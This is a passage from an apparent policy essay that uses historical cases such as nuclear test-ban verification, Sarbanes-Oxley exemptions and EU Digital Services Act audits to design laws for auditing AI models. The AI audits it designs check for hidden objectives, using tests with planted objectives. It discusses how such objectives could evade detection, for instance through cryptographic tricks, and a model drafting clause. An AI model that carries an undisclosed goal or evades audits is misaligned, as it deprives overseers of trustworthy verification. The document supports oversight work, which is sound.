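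By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. But governments considered a full ban only briefly in the late 1970s, and did not return to multilateral talks on one until 1994. In the three decades after the early talks failed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

By then the limit had defenders. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the country keep up an extensive underground testing programme. Weapons laboratories designed their bombs around those tests, so they had much more to lose from a full ban after 1963 than before.

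In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine report in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits. The 150-kiloton limit was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons. The treaty's text, available from the Federation of American Scientists, again commits both countries to continue negotiating a full ban but sets no deadline.

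The two governments then argued for years about whether Soviet tests were too large. Seismologists had to calculate an explosion's energy from the size of its waves, and the ground under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of them than the ground under the main Soviet site. By later formulas that Richards and Zavales quote, a magnitude of 4.75 means about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the Soviet site. American officials corrected for about half the difference the data suggested, and from 1981 to 1990 they repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

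Officials also made the remaining uncertainty look worse than it was. They told Congress that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, but combining two independent methods of that quality would have reduced the factor to 1.6, and combining three would have reduced it to 1.5. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the proposal while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet territory. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the institutions responsible for judging whether a treaty was verifiable opposed further limits on testing. Paine worked for an environmental group that favoured a ban and had set up its own stations in the Soviet Union, but the White House's rejection of the proposal supports their conclusion.

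The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty covers nuclear explosions of any size but is still not in force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Worries about detecting small or concealed tests contributed to the US decision not to ratify in 1999, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019). But countries have conducted fewer than a dozen tests in the past three decades, after more than 2,000 before that. Most governments have behaved as if the ban applied, although the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

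Monitors can now identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and they detected all six tests that North Korea declared, according to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026). In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a weapon in June 2020. The monitoring system recorded two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for anyone to determine their cause from those data. The treaty provides further tools for such disputes, including on-site inspections, but the CTBTO can use them only after the treaty enters into force. Countries that refuse to ratify because small tests are hard to verify therefore help to delay the use of tools that could make verification easier.

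### Auditors for small companies

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of American public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. Section 404(b) also requires each company's outside auditor to report on that assessment every year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly gave smaller companies more time to comply, for example in its *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2008).

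| Decision | First fiscal years for which smaller companies would need the auditor's report |
|---|---|
| SEC, 2006 | Those ending on or after 15 December 2008 |
| SEC, 2008 | Those ending on or after 15 December 2009 |
| SEC, 2009 | Those ending on or after 15 June 2010 |
| Congress, 2010 | None |

In 2009 the SEC again delayed the date for small companies to comply with SOX 404(b), while its staff finished a large study and the companies got ready, according to Cooley's *SEC extends SOX 404(b) compliance date—again—for non-accelerated filers*. By then the delays added up to more than five years. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, promised "no further Commission extensions", and the SEC granted none. But in July 2010, before the first reports were due, Congress permanently exempted these companies through the Dodd-Frank Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

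The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, attributes the exemptions to concerns about cost, managers' readiness and the effect on stock market listings. The 2010 exemption covered companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. Congress widened it in 2012. In 2020 the SEC added low-revenue companies whose public shares were worth much more, as Cooley's *SEC Amends ‘Accelerated Filer’ Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020) describes.

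Auditors had been writing these reports for larger companies since 2004, so better methods could have ended the delay only by making the work much cheaper. The exemption may have been sensible, since the nearly 6,000 companies it covered made up only about 6% of the value of American shares. But Congress had originally included these companies, and a delay meant to give them time to prepare became a permanent exemption.

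### Sustainability reports

The EU planned to raise the level of assurance for companies' sustainability reports in two steps. Under the old version of Article 26a of its Audit Directive, the European Commission was to adopt standards for limited assurance, the lower level, by 1 October 2026. It could then adopt standards for reasonable assurance by 1 October 2028, after assessing whether that level was feasible for auditors and companies.

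In February 2026, more than two and a half years before the later deadline, the EU removed the plan for reasonable assurance. Legislators said in a recital of *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that they wanted to avoid higher costs for companies. A feasibility assessment could have considered those costs, but the recital doesn't cite one. The proposal had already ruled out the move to reasonable assurance, according to *Omnibus package*, a page from Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF.

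The same directive postponed the standards for limited assurance to July 2027. It also limited mandatory reporting to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees. These are the companies best able to afford reasonable assurance, so the narrower scope weakened the argument that it costs too much.

### Residues in meat

American food law tied a limit to what tests could detect. The 1958 Delaney Clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve food additives that cause cancer. In 1962 Congress made an exception for some drugs and feed additives given to farm animals. This exception is called the DES proviso, after diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster. It lets the FDA approve such a substance if government-approved methods will find "no residue" in the edible parts of the animal.

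This made the rule depend on the instruments. A steak containing 1 part per billion of a drug would pass a test that can only detect 10 parts per billion or more, but fail one that can detect 0.1 parts per billion. As chemists developed more sensitive methods, the exception was at risk of disappearing.

The FDA responded in 1987 by defining "no residue" as a level of risk. Under this definition, a residue that the approved test detects can still count as "no residue" if it poses a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in 1 million (FDA, 2002).

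In an invented example, animal studies suggest that a drug poses this risk when it makes up 1 part per billion of a person's diet. If beef is a fifth of the diet and nothing else contains the drug, the beef may contain up to 5 parts per billion. Chemists may find it easiest to measure one breakdown product of the drug, called a marker. If the marker makes up 40% of the harmful residue, the test must show no more than 2 parts per billion of the marker in the beef. A better instrument can measure the marker more accurately but doesn't change this limit.

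Critics can fairly object that the agency read "no residue" to mean "a little residue". The advantage of this reading is that the permitted level depends on the estimated danger. A law requiring AI developers to remove every harmful behaviour that auditors can find would have the same problem as the original food rule, because good testers will always find something. Legislators should decide separately how often a failure may happen and how well auditors must be able to measure it.

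The food rules also push companies to improve verification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company seeking approval must submit a test that can check compliance. If no method can reliably measure the residue, the FDA may prohibit the substance, according to the Department of Justice's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*. A company that wants to sell its drug therefore has good reason to develop one. By contrast, if AI audits were capped at what auditors can verify today, a developer without a verification method would face less scrutiny.

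### Why some limits last

Better verification alone did not end the limits. About 25 years before the negotiations that produced a full ban on nuclear tests, seismologists had reached the accuracy that the United States wanted. Auditors could already check small companies' controls when Congress exempted those companies. In both cases, powerful groups benefited from the limit and had years to defend it.

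The food rule tightened without a new decision because the law already tied it to the approved tests. The audit requirement for small companies was also due to take effect automatically, but the SEC could postpone it without showing that auditors could not do the work. A fixed date is therefore weak if officials can easily change it.

Seismology also received money because each side wanted to know what the other was testing, whether or not a treaty followed. AI developers similarly have their own reasons to look for hidden objectives, because a model that has one may be useless to them or dangerous. So this research could continue even if audits left hidden objectives out. But developers have less reason to help outsiders use the resulting methods, or to publish how often those methods fail.

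Four chosen cases can't show how often such limits end. The nuclear limit ended on paper soon after the Cold War did, and the end of the Cold War probably mattered more than anything in the earlier treaties. Cost was the main issue for small companies and in the EU's final decision on sustainability reports, so neither clearly shows what happens when verification improves. Limits and delays can also end as planned, though late. Congress's car exhaust standards, for example, mostly took effect after several postponements. None of the four laws had all the safeguards described below, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong without those safeguards than of how well the safeguards work.

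### Writing the expiry into the law

Legislators should first ask whether more money, access or research could remove the limit, since an expiry date won't help if a mathematical proof shows that verification is impossible. If the limit looks temporary, the law needs to set a date when the limit ends, define a test of whether auditors are ready, and appoint someone independent to run that test. It also needs to fund better methods and say what happens if nobody acts.

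The expiry date should depend on what auditors lack. If they lack only access, the limit could end as soon as the law grants it. Training enough specialists might take two or three years. If verification requires a scientific discovery, nobody can predict how long that will take, so a short limit that officials can renew after a failed test makes more sense than a long one. A distant date also gives opponents more time to remove it, as happened with the EU's plan to require reasonable assurance.

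American negotiators proposed something like a readiness test in February 1960. They wanted to ban underground explosions above the smallest size the parties could adequately monitor, a seismic magnitude of 4.75, and then lower that threshold through joint research. The Soviet Union accepted much of the plan but not the inspections, and the proposal failed. Stations could read magnitude from their instruments, but the 1974 treaty set its limit in kilotons, which seismologists had to calculate using disputed corrections. For AI audits, the number of planted objectives that auditors find is similarly harder to dispute than whether methods are "sufficiently mature".

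Even a simple count needs careful statistics. Suppose the legislature wants auditors to catch 80% of planted objectives, and the test uses 100 models that each have one. It could require auditors to find 80 of them, or it could require 87, which is enough to be 95% confident that the true catch rate is above 80%. The table shows how likely auditors are to pass each version if the results are independent.

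| True catch rate | Chance of finding at least 80 of 100 | Chance of finding at least 87 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | Less than 1% |
| 80% | 56% | 5% |
| 85% | 93% | 35% |
| 90% | More than 99% | 88% |

Under the stricter version, auditors who catch 85% would fail the test about two times in three, so the limit would remain even though they were good enough. The looser version would sometimes end the limit before auditors were good enough. A larger test reduces both errors but costs more. If the claim concerns a catastrophic risk and auditors may still report that they could not reach a conclusion, ending the limit slightly early does little harm, which favours the looser version.

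The test must count false alarms too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commercial models have a hidden objective, and auditors catch 80% of these but wrongly flag 10% of the others. They will flag 8 models correctly and 99 wrongly. Legislators might still want audits for hidden objectives, because a flag could start a closer investigation, but they should not let a flag automatically block a release.

Developers shouldn't run the test, because they would bear the cost of a wider audit. Auditors shouldn't run it either, because a wider audit would bring them more work. The nuclear case shows that a government agency can have a conflict of interest too. An AI agency that also promotes the national industry would be a poor choice, as would a defence department that buys the models.

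In the 1980s the Reagan administration preferred to measure nuclear tests with a method that required a cable in the ground about ten metres from the explosion. The method worked only for announced tests, so perfecting it would not have made a full ban easier to verify, since that requires finding secret ones. Tests of AI auditors should likewise use methods that the auditors could apply to a commercial model.

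Scientists can measure how well a method works, but they can't decide on scientific grounds whether it works well enough. Richards and Zavales criticise the use of technical experts to settle political questions in the early nuclear test-ban debates. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment asked how small an explosion seismologists could monitor with high confidence and how accurately they could measure its size, and used the answers to inform the political debate. An audit law can also keep technical and political questions separate if the legislature sets the pass mark and an independent office counts the results.

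Good tests are expensive. If a test used 100 models with planted objectives and 100 without, examining all 200 would cost $60 million to $120 million at Brundage and colleagues' prices for a first-level audit. Software that runs audits could make this much cheaper, but only if human auditors would use the same software in practice. A levy on large developers could pay for the tests and for research. Legislation should set the levy so that developers cannot reduce it when they dislike the results.

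Finally, the law should end the limit automatically unless the independent office publishes evidence that auditors failed the test. Officials who missed the deadline or never held the test could not extend the limit.

### A model clause

A short clause for hidden objectives might read as follows.

A law could exempt auditors until 1 January 2030 from having to conclude whether a model has a hidden objective. By 1 July 2029, and every year after that while the exemption lasts, the Testing Office would give registered auditors 100 models with planted objectives and 100 without. Auditors would have the same access, time and staff as in an audit under the law. They would pass if they found at least 80 of the planted objectives and wrongly flagged no more than 10 of the other models. The exemption would end on 1 January 2030 unless the Office had published the results of a test that auditors failed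 in the previous 12 months, and each such failure would extend it by one year. Nobody with a financial interest in a developer or an auditor could work for the Office or prepare its models. Large developers would pay a yearly levy to cover the tests and research into better methods. After three failures, the Office would have to report whether it expects any method to pass, and propose a related claim that auditors could check instead.

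If the limit ends before auditors have good methods, they will have to examine the claim but may report that they could not reach a conclusion, so the clause doesn't require the impossible. Paragraph 7 is there because nobody yet knows whether the limit on detecting hidden objectives is wholly temporary. Without that paragraph, the Office could extend the limit every year and never ask whether the legislature had chosen the wrong claim.

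### How to get around it

The clause doesn't define "hidden objective", so a developer could admit that its model consistently favours the company's products but call this a "tendency", which the auditor need not examine. It would help to define the term by behaviour, for example as a goal that changes what the model does and that the model doesn't disclose when asked. Some borderline cases would still end up in court.

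The people who prepare the models can also decide the result, either by planting objectives so obvious that any auditor would pass or by using cryptographic tricks that no auditor could detect. Several laboratories should prepare the models separately, and the Office should publish their methods after each test so that outsiders can judge whether the test was fair.

Auditors might even fail the test on purpose. An audit firm that fears lawsuits over missed objectives may prefer to keep objectives out of its audits, and the clause doesn't reward it for doing well. The Office could pay a bonus for each correct answer and deduct more for each false accusation. It could also invite university researchers to take the same test. Comparing their scores with the firm's would show whether it had done suspiciously badly.

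A developer could instead keep good detection methods to itself. If its own researchers can find 95% of planted objectives with a tool that outside auditors have never seen, the auditors may fail the test, in which case the limit would continue. The law could require developers to let registered auditors use any detection method the developers rely on in their own safety claims. Developers might then make fewer such claims or do less research on detection, so the levy would have to fund that research outside the companies.

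Legislators can also leave the clause unchanged and reduce the number of companies that need an audit. Congress and the SEC kept widening the exemption for smaller companies, and the EU raised its size thresholds for sustainability reporting. If an AI law covered only developers above a certain revenue, a later amendment could raise that threshold until the law covered few of them. The Office's yearly report should therefore give the number of developers and models the law still covers.

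A future legislature can repeal any expiry clause. In the EU and the United States, lawmakers removed the planned requirements through large packages of changes, where a single provision could attract little attention. A legislature can make quiet repeal harder by requiring the Office to publish its latest results whenever someone introduces a bill to extend the limit. Legislators could still vote for the extension, but they would know whether auditors had passed.

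## Reporting and acting on what could not be verified

A legislature can keep an unverifiable claim within the audit by letting the auditor issue a disclaimer of opinion on it. Financial auditors have long had this option. The auditors of Europe's largest online platforms have used it every year since 2024, often for reasons that had little to do with what they could verify.

### Four opinions

A financial auditor who has enough evidence and finds no serious error gives an unqualified, or clean, opinion. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) describes the three alternatives. The auditor chooses among them based on whether the accounts are wrong or evidence is missing, and how much of the accounts the problem affects.

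| | Serious but confined problem | Serious and pervasive problem |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it affects many parts of the accounts, a substantial proportion of them, or something fundamental to understanding them. Suppose a retailer has 20 shops and a flood destroys the stock records of one. The auditor will probably qualify the opinion and approve the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the missing records. If the retailer didn't count the stock in any shop, the auditor may have to disclaim an opinion, as in an archived PCAOB sample disclaimer for a company that did not count its inventory. If the auditor counts the stock and finds that half of it doesn't exist, the opinion will be adverse.

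An auditor who disclaims must explain why the evidence was insufficient and still report any serious errors they know about. If managers caused this gap by restricting the audit, the auditor must first ask them to lift the restriction, then normally tell the board and look for other evidence. If the gap could still hide pervasive errors, the standard tells the auditor to withdraw where that is practicable and legal, and to disclaim only if it isn't. Withdrawing from a mandatory AI audit would be a poor outcome because the public would get no report. The law could require the auditor to stay and disclaim, or at least to tell the regulator why they left.

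An AI audit law should also depart from accounting practice by asking for a separate conclusion on each claim. Financial auditors give one opinion on the accounts as a whole. If that opinion is adverse or a disclaimer, they may not give a clean opinion on one part of the accounts in the same report. A developer's claims about its security are largely separate from its claims about its model's objectives, but under this rule one unverifiable claim could prevent the auditor from giving a clean opinion on any other.

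### What platform auditors concluded

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits, which Zornetta (2026) considers one of the act's most significant innovations for dealing with unverifiable disclosures. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, the auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why, but the rules do not list acceptable reasons.

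In the 2025 round, the latest with complete totals, 79% of conclusions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). A year earlier the figures were 72%, 17% and 11%. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived. Of the 23 services in the 2025 round, 19 received a negative overall opinion. Facebook and Instagram received none.

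The percentages for each year add up to 100, so they leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. This can make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose an auditor gives a platform 70 positive conclusions, 20 with comments and 10 negative ones. The next year nothing changes at the platform, but the auditor reaches no conclusion on 8 of the 10 obligations that had received negative ones. The positive share rises from 70% to 76%, and the negative share falls from 10% to 2%.

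KPMG's figures for individual obligations do include the missing conclusions. These are some of them for 2025, with rounding.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content about the decision | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
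| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The entries in the last column have different causes, so they don't measure how hard each obligation is to verify. At Zalando, an online fashion shop, auditors said they had too little evidence. At Facebook and Instagram, the main reason was that the Commission was investigating the same obligations.

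When there was no investigation, auditors usually reached a conclusion even on very vague obligations. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly assessed compliance with the systemic risk rules by checking procedures. They asked whether a platform had documented a risk assessment and linked each risk to a remedy, then generally gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments.

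Some of the audits' real limits appeared outside the reports' disclaimers, so a count of disclaimers would miss them. In its report on YouTube, the accounting firm EY stated under "inherent limitations" that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte and called this a white flag, since recommendation algorithms are a major source of the risks that platforms have to assess. An AI auditor could likewise approve a developer's risk assessment and add in the small print that nobody had examined the model.

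### Declining to judge during an investigation

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok. Both firms argued that the Commission might have contrary evidence they had not seen. EY did not blame Facebook for the gap and reported that the company had cooperated fully. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes both firms, had advised auditors to withhold many such conclusions. Albert suspects the auditors feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

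The auditors were right that they could not see the European Commission's evidence. The Commission said in *Parliamentary question* (2025), a reply to a member of the European Parliament, that its findings stay confidential until it takes a decision. But Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that explicitly lets auditors skip an obligation under investigation. The auditors' argument would also excuse them from far too much, because somebody else might always know more, and reasonable assurance does not require having all the evidence that exists.

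FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, reached conclusions despite an open investigation. Some were negative, including one about a separate assessment of risks from X's use of data, which X said it had made but never produced. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation among its reasons, and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating.

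According to KPMG, X had no negative conclusions on individual obligations in 2025. It still received a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although the Commission's rules provide for a negative opinion only when at least one conclusion is negative. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, also because of the number of investigations.

FTI's work had problems too. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, FTI found that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the act requires, which contradicted the Commission's preliminary charges. Auditors therefore have some reason to fear contradicting a regulator. But when the two disagree openly, outsiders can at least ask what evidence each used.

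Auditors were still withholding conclusions in the 2026 round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the first reports on 1 December, before all of them were out. KPMG declined to assess how TikTok protects minors because regulators were investigating, and Deloitte excluded seven potential risks at the online marketplace Shein. FTI, by contrast, found that Pornhub had failed to comply with the rules on minors for the second year running.

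### What the Commission did next

The Commission did not treat the missing conclusions as urgent. In November 2024, one of its officials called the first round of audits largely a success but did not rule out regulatory action (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). Albert reported that by December 2025 the Commission had still not formally addressed whether auditors may decline to give a conclusion because of an investigation.

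The Commission relied on its own powers instead. By KPMG's count, it had sent 58 requests for information by January 2026, and 15 of them had led to investigations. Five of the investigations had produced preliminary findings, and three had ended, one with a fine and two with binding commitments.

Some of these cases covered duties on which auditors had reached no conclusion. In 2024, EY reached none on several of Facebook's duties concerning reports of illegal content and users' complaints. In October 2025, the Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had made it too difficult to report illegal content and to complain. It accepted Meta's commitments in November 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*. Reporting illegal content will take at most two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta has four months to make the changes. The Commission has also issued preliminary findings on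 under-age users (The Paypers, *Meta breaches DSA on minor age verification*) and on fraudulent advertisements (*Comisia Europeană acuză Meta de încălcarea regulamentului serviciilor digitale*, in Romanian).

When an auditor declines to give a conclusion, this does little harm to enforcement if the regulator can investigate for itself. But Facebook's users waited two years after the first audit for a promise of a simpler form, even though an auditor could have counted the clicks the existing form required in an afternoon. The audit rules may have contributed to the delay, because they tie recommendations to conclusions that are negative or have comments. Without a conclusion, the platform had no recommendation to carry out.

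### Five responses to a disclaimer

When an auditor lacks the evidence to give an opinion on an AI developer's claim, the regulator has to decide what the developer may do in the meantime. The decision should depend mainly on why the evidence is missing and how much harm could follow if the claim is false.

Publishing the disclaimer and its reasons takes little effort, and it helps people who are free to act on it. After Deloitte disclaimed an opinion on Cray, a supercomputer maker, an investor who followed the company told Compliance Week that the disclaimer called the quality of Cray's earnings into question. Investors can respond by selling their shares. But publication is not enough when the risk falls mainly on bystanders. Patients, for example, can't protect themselves from an AI-assisted attack on their hospital by reading an audit report.

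If the developer has the evidence and won't hand it over, the regulator should order access and set a deadline. The Commission's rules already entitle platform auditors to the necessary data, staff, premises and testing environments. An order doesn't help if the auditor has already seen everything the developer has. In the platform audits, the missing evidence was in the Commission's own files, and the Commission could have told auditors to reach conclusions from the evidence they had.

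Restricting how a model is used lets people benefit from it where the unverified claim matters least. If auditors can't tell how good a model is at breaking into networks, the developer might sell it as a writing assistant but not let it run unsupervised on customers' servers. Someone has to check that customers comply, and the restriction fails completely if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

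Monitoring after release can provide evidence that testing could not. Suppose an auditor can't confirm that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, because the test prompts don't resemble real ones. The developer could release the chatbot to a small group and let the auditor examine a random 30,000 of their conversations. If none contained dangerous advice, the auditor could conclude with about 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the rate for that group is below 1 in 10,000. Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit conclusions expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, such as after a major update. Like incident reports, monitoring detects harm only after it happens, which is too late if the first occurrence could be catastrophic.

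Finally, the regulator can refuse permission. American securities regulation has a similar rule. According to the *Financial Reporting Manual* of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its staff treat accounts audited by a firm not registered with the PCAOB as "not audited" and the filing as deficient. In *Accounting Series Release No. 115* (1970), the SEC also questioned whether audit opinions with very serious qualifications met its requirements for companies registering securities.

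A company can solve the first of these problems by hiring a registered firm, but an AI developer can't get an opinion that no auditor can give, so refusing permission would amount to a ban. Refusal is reasonable if the developer caused the gap, or if the possible harm is so severe that legislators would accept a ban. But it also makes honest disclaimers less likely, because an auditor whose disclaimer would cost the client a year's revenue is under pressure to decide that the evidence was sufficient.

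### How people can abuse disclaimers

Auditors can disclaim to save work, avoid a lawsuit or stay on good terms with a client. A regulator can make this harder by listing the acceptable reasons, and an open investigation should not be one of them. Auditors should also have to state what further evidence they would have needed to reach a conclusion. The regulator could give a sample of the disclaimed claims to a second auditor. If the second auditor regularly reached conclusions from the same evidence, the regulator could suspend the first auditor's registration. Official totals should count disclaimers, so that an audit firm can't improve a client's results by leaving out difficult claims.

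Developers can cause a disclaimer by failing to keep records. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to preserve the documents behind their risk assessments and give them to regulators on request. FTI could not verify that X had kept these documents, or that they had existed, so it reached no conclusion. A better rule would count a missing record as a failure, even if the claim it would have supported remains unsettled.

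A developer can also replace a critical auditor with one who is likely to disclaim, as X did. Banning changes of auditor would go too far, because some other EU audit rules require rotation to protect auditors' independence. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The law could add that a negative finding stays in force until a new auditor has tested the same point and reached a different conclusion, so that a disclaimer would not erase it.

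### Five claims in one audit

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to consumers and businesses. The law requires reasonable assurance on five claims and gives the auditor full access.

| Claim | Evidence | Limit | Opinion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls on the weights operated all year | Access logs for ten months; two months missing after a software change, but network records show no transfer large enough to contain the weights | Temporary: missing records | Qualified | A fine for the missing logs and a new check in six months |
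| The model refuses at least 99.5% of harmful requests | 30 failures in a random sample of 10,000 harmful requests from real users | None for ordinary use | Unqualified | Publish the rate and repeat the test after each major change |
| The model's ability to help make a biological weapon is below the legal threshold | Ten experts worked for eight weeks with a version without safety training and stayed below the threshold | Partly temporary: better testers or methods might get further | Qualified | The developer may sell access but not publish the weights |
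| The model has no hidden objective | Two teams with the weights and training data found none; in a trial, their methods missed 5 of 20 planted objectives | Unclear, and perhaps partly principled | Disclaimer | Publish the search and its miss rate, monitor the model, and keep it from unsupervised work on its successors |
| The deployed model is the one the auditor tested | File fingerprints match on the consumer servers, but the business servers run a later version | None | Adverse | Withdraw the later version until an auditor has tested it |

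The auditor should check the last claim first, because the tests of the model apply only to the version the auditor examined. A file fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file, and practically any change to the model changes the code. The business servers handle 30% of the traffic, which is substantial enough to make the opinion adverse rather than qualified. The developer can correct this within a day by restoring the version the auditor tested.

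The unqualified opinion on refusals confirms the stated failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is low enough. With 30 failures in 10,000 requests, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 0.41%, below the promised 0.5%. But people who try hundreds of wordings to get past the safeguards will succeed more often than the sample suggests.

Both qualified opinions leave a question unanswered, but the regulator responds differently to each because the causes differ. The developer lost its own logs, so it pays a fine. It did nothing wrong in the weapons tests, but a government laboratory might get further than the ten experts did, so the developer has to protect the weights from state attackers. That requirement makes the missing logs more serious. Without the network records, the auditor might have had to disclaim an opinion on security as well.

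Every frontier developer would currently get a disclaimer on hidden objectives, so refusing permission on that ground would stop them all. The regulator in this example instead bars the model from work where a hidden objective could do the most damage. Someone who believes current models could already cause a catastrophe would reasonably prefer to refuse permission. The restrictions should tighten as models become more capable, even if the auditor's opinion stays the same.

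If the developer had refused to hand over the training data, the auditor would again disclaim an opinion on hidden objectives. But the regulator should then order the developer to provide the data by a set date, and suspend sales if the developer failed to do so.
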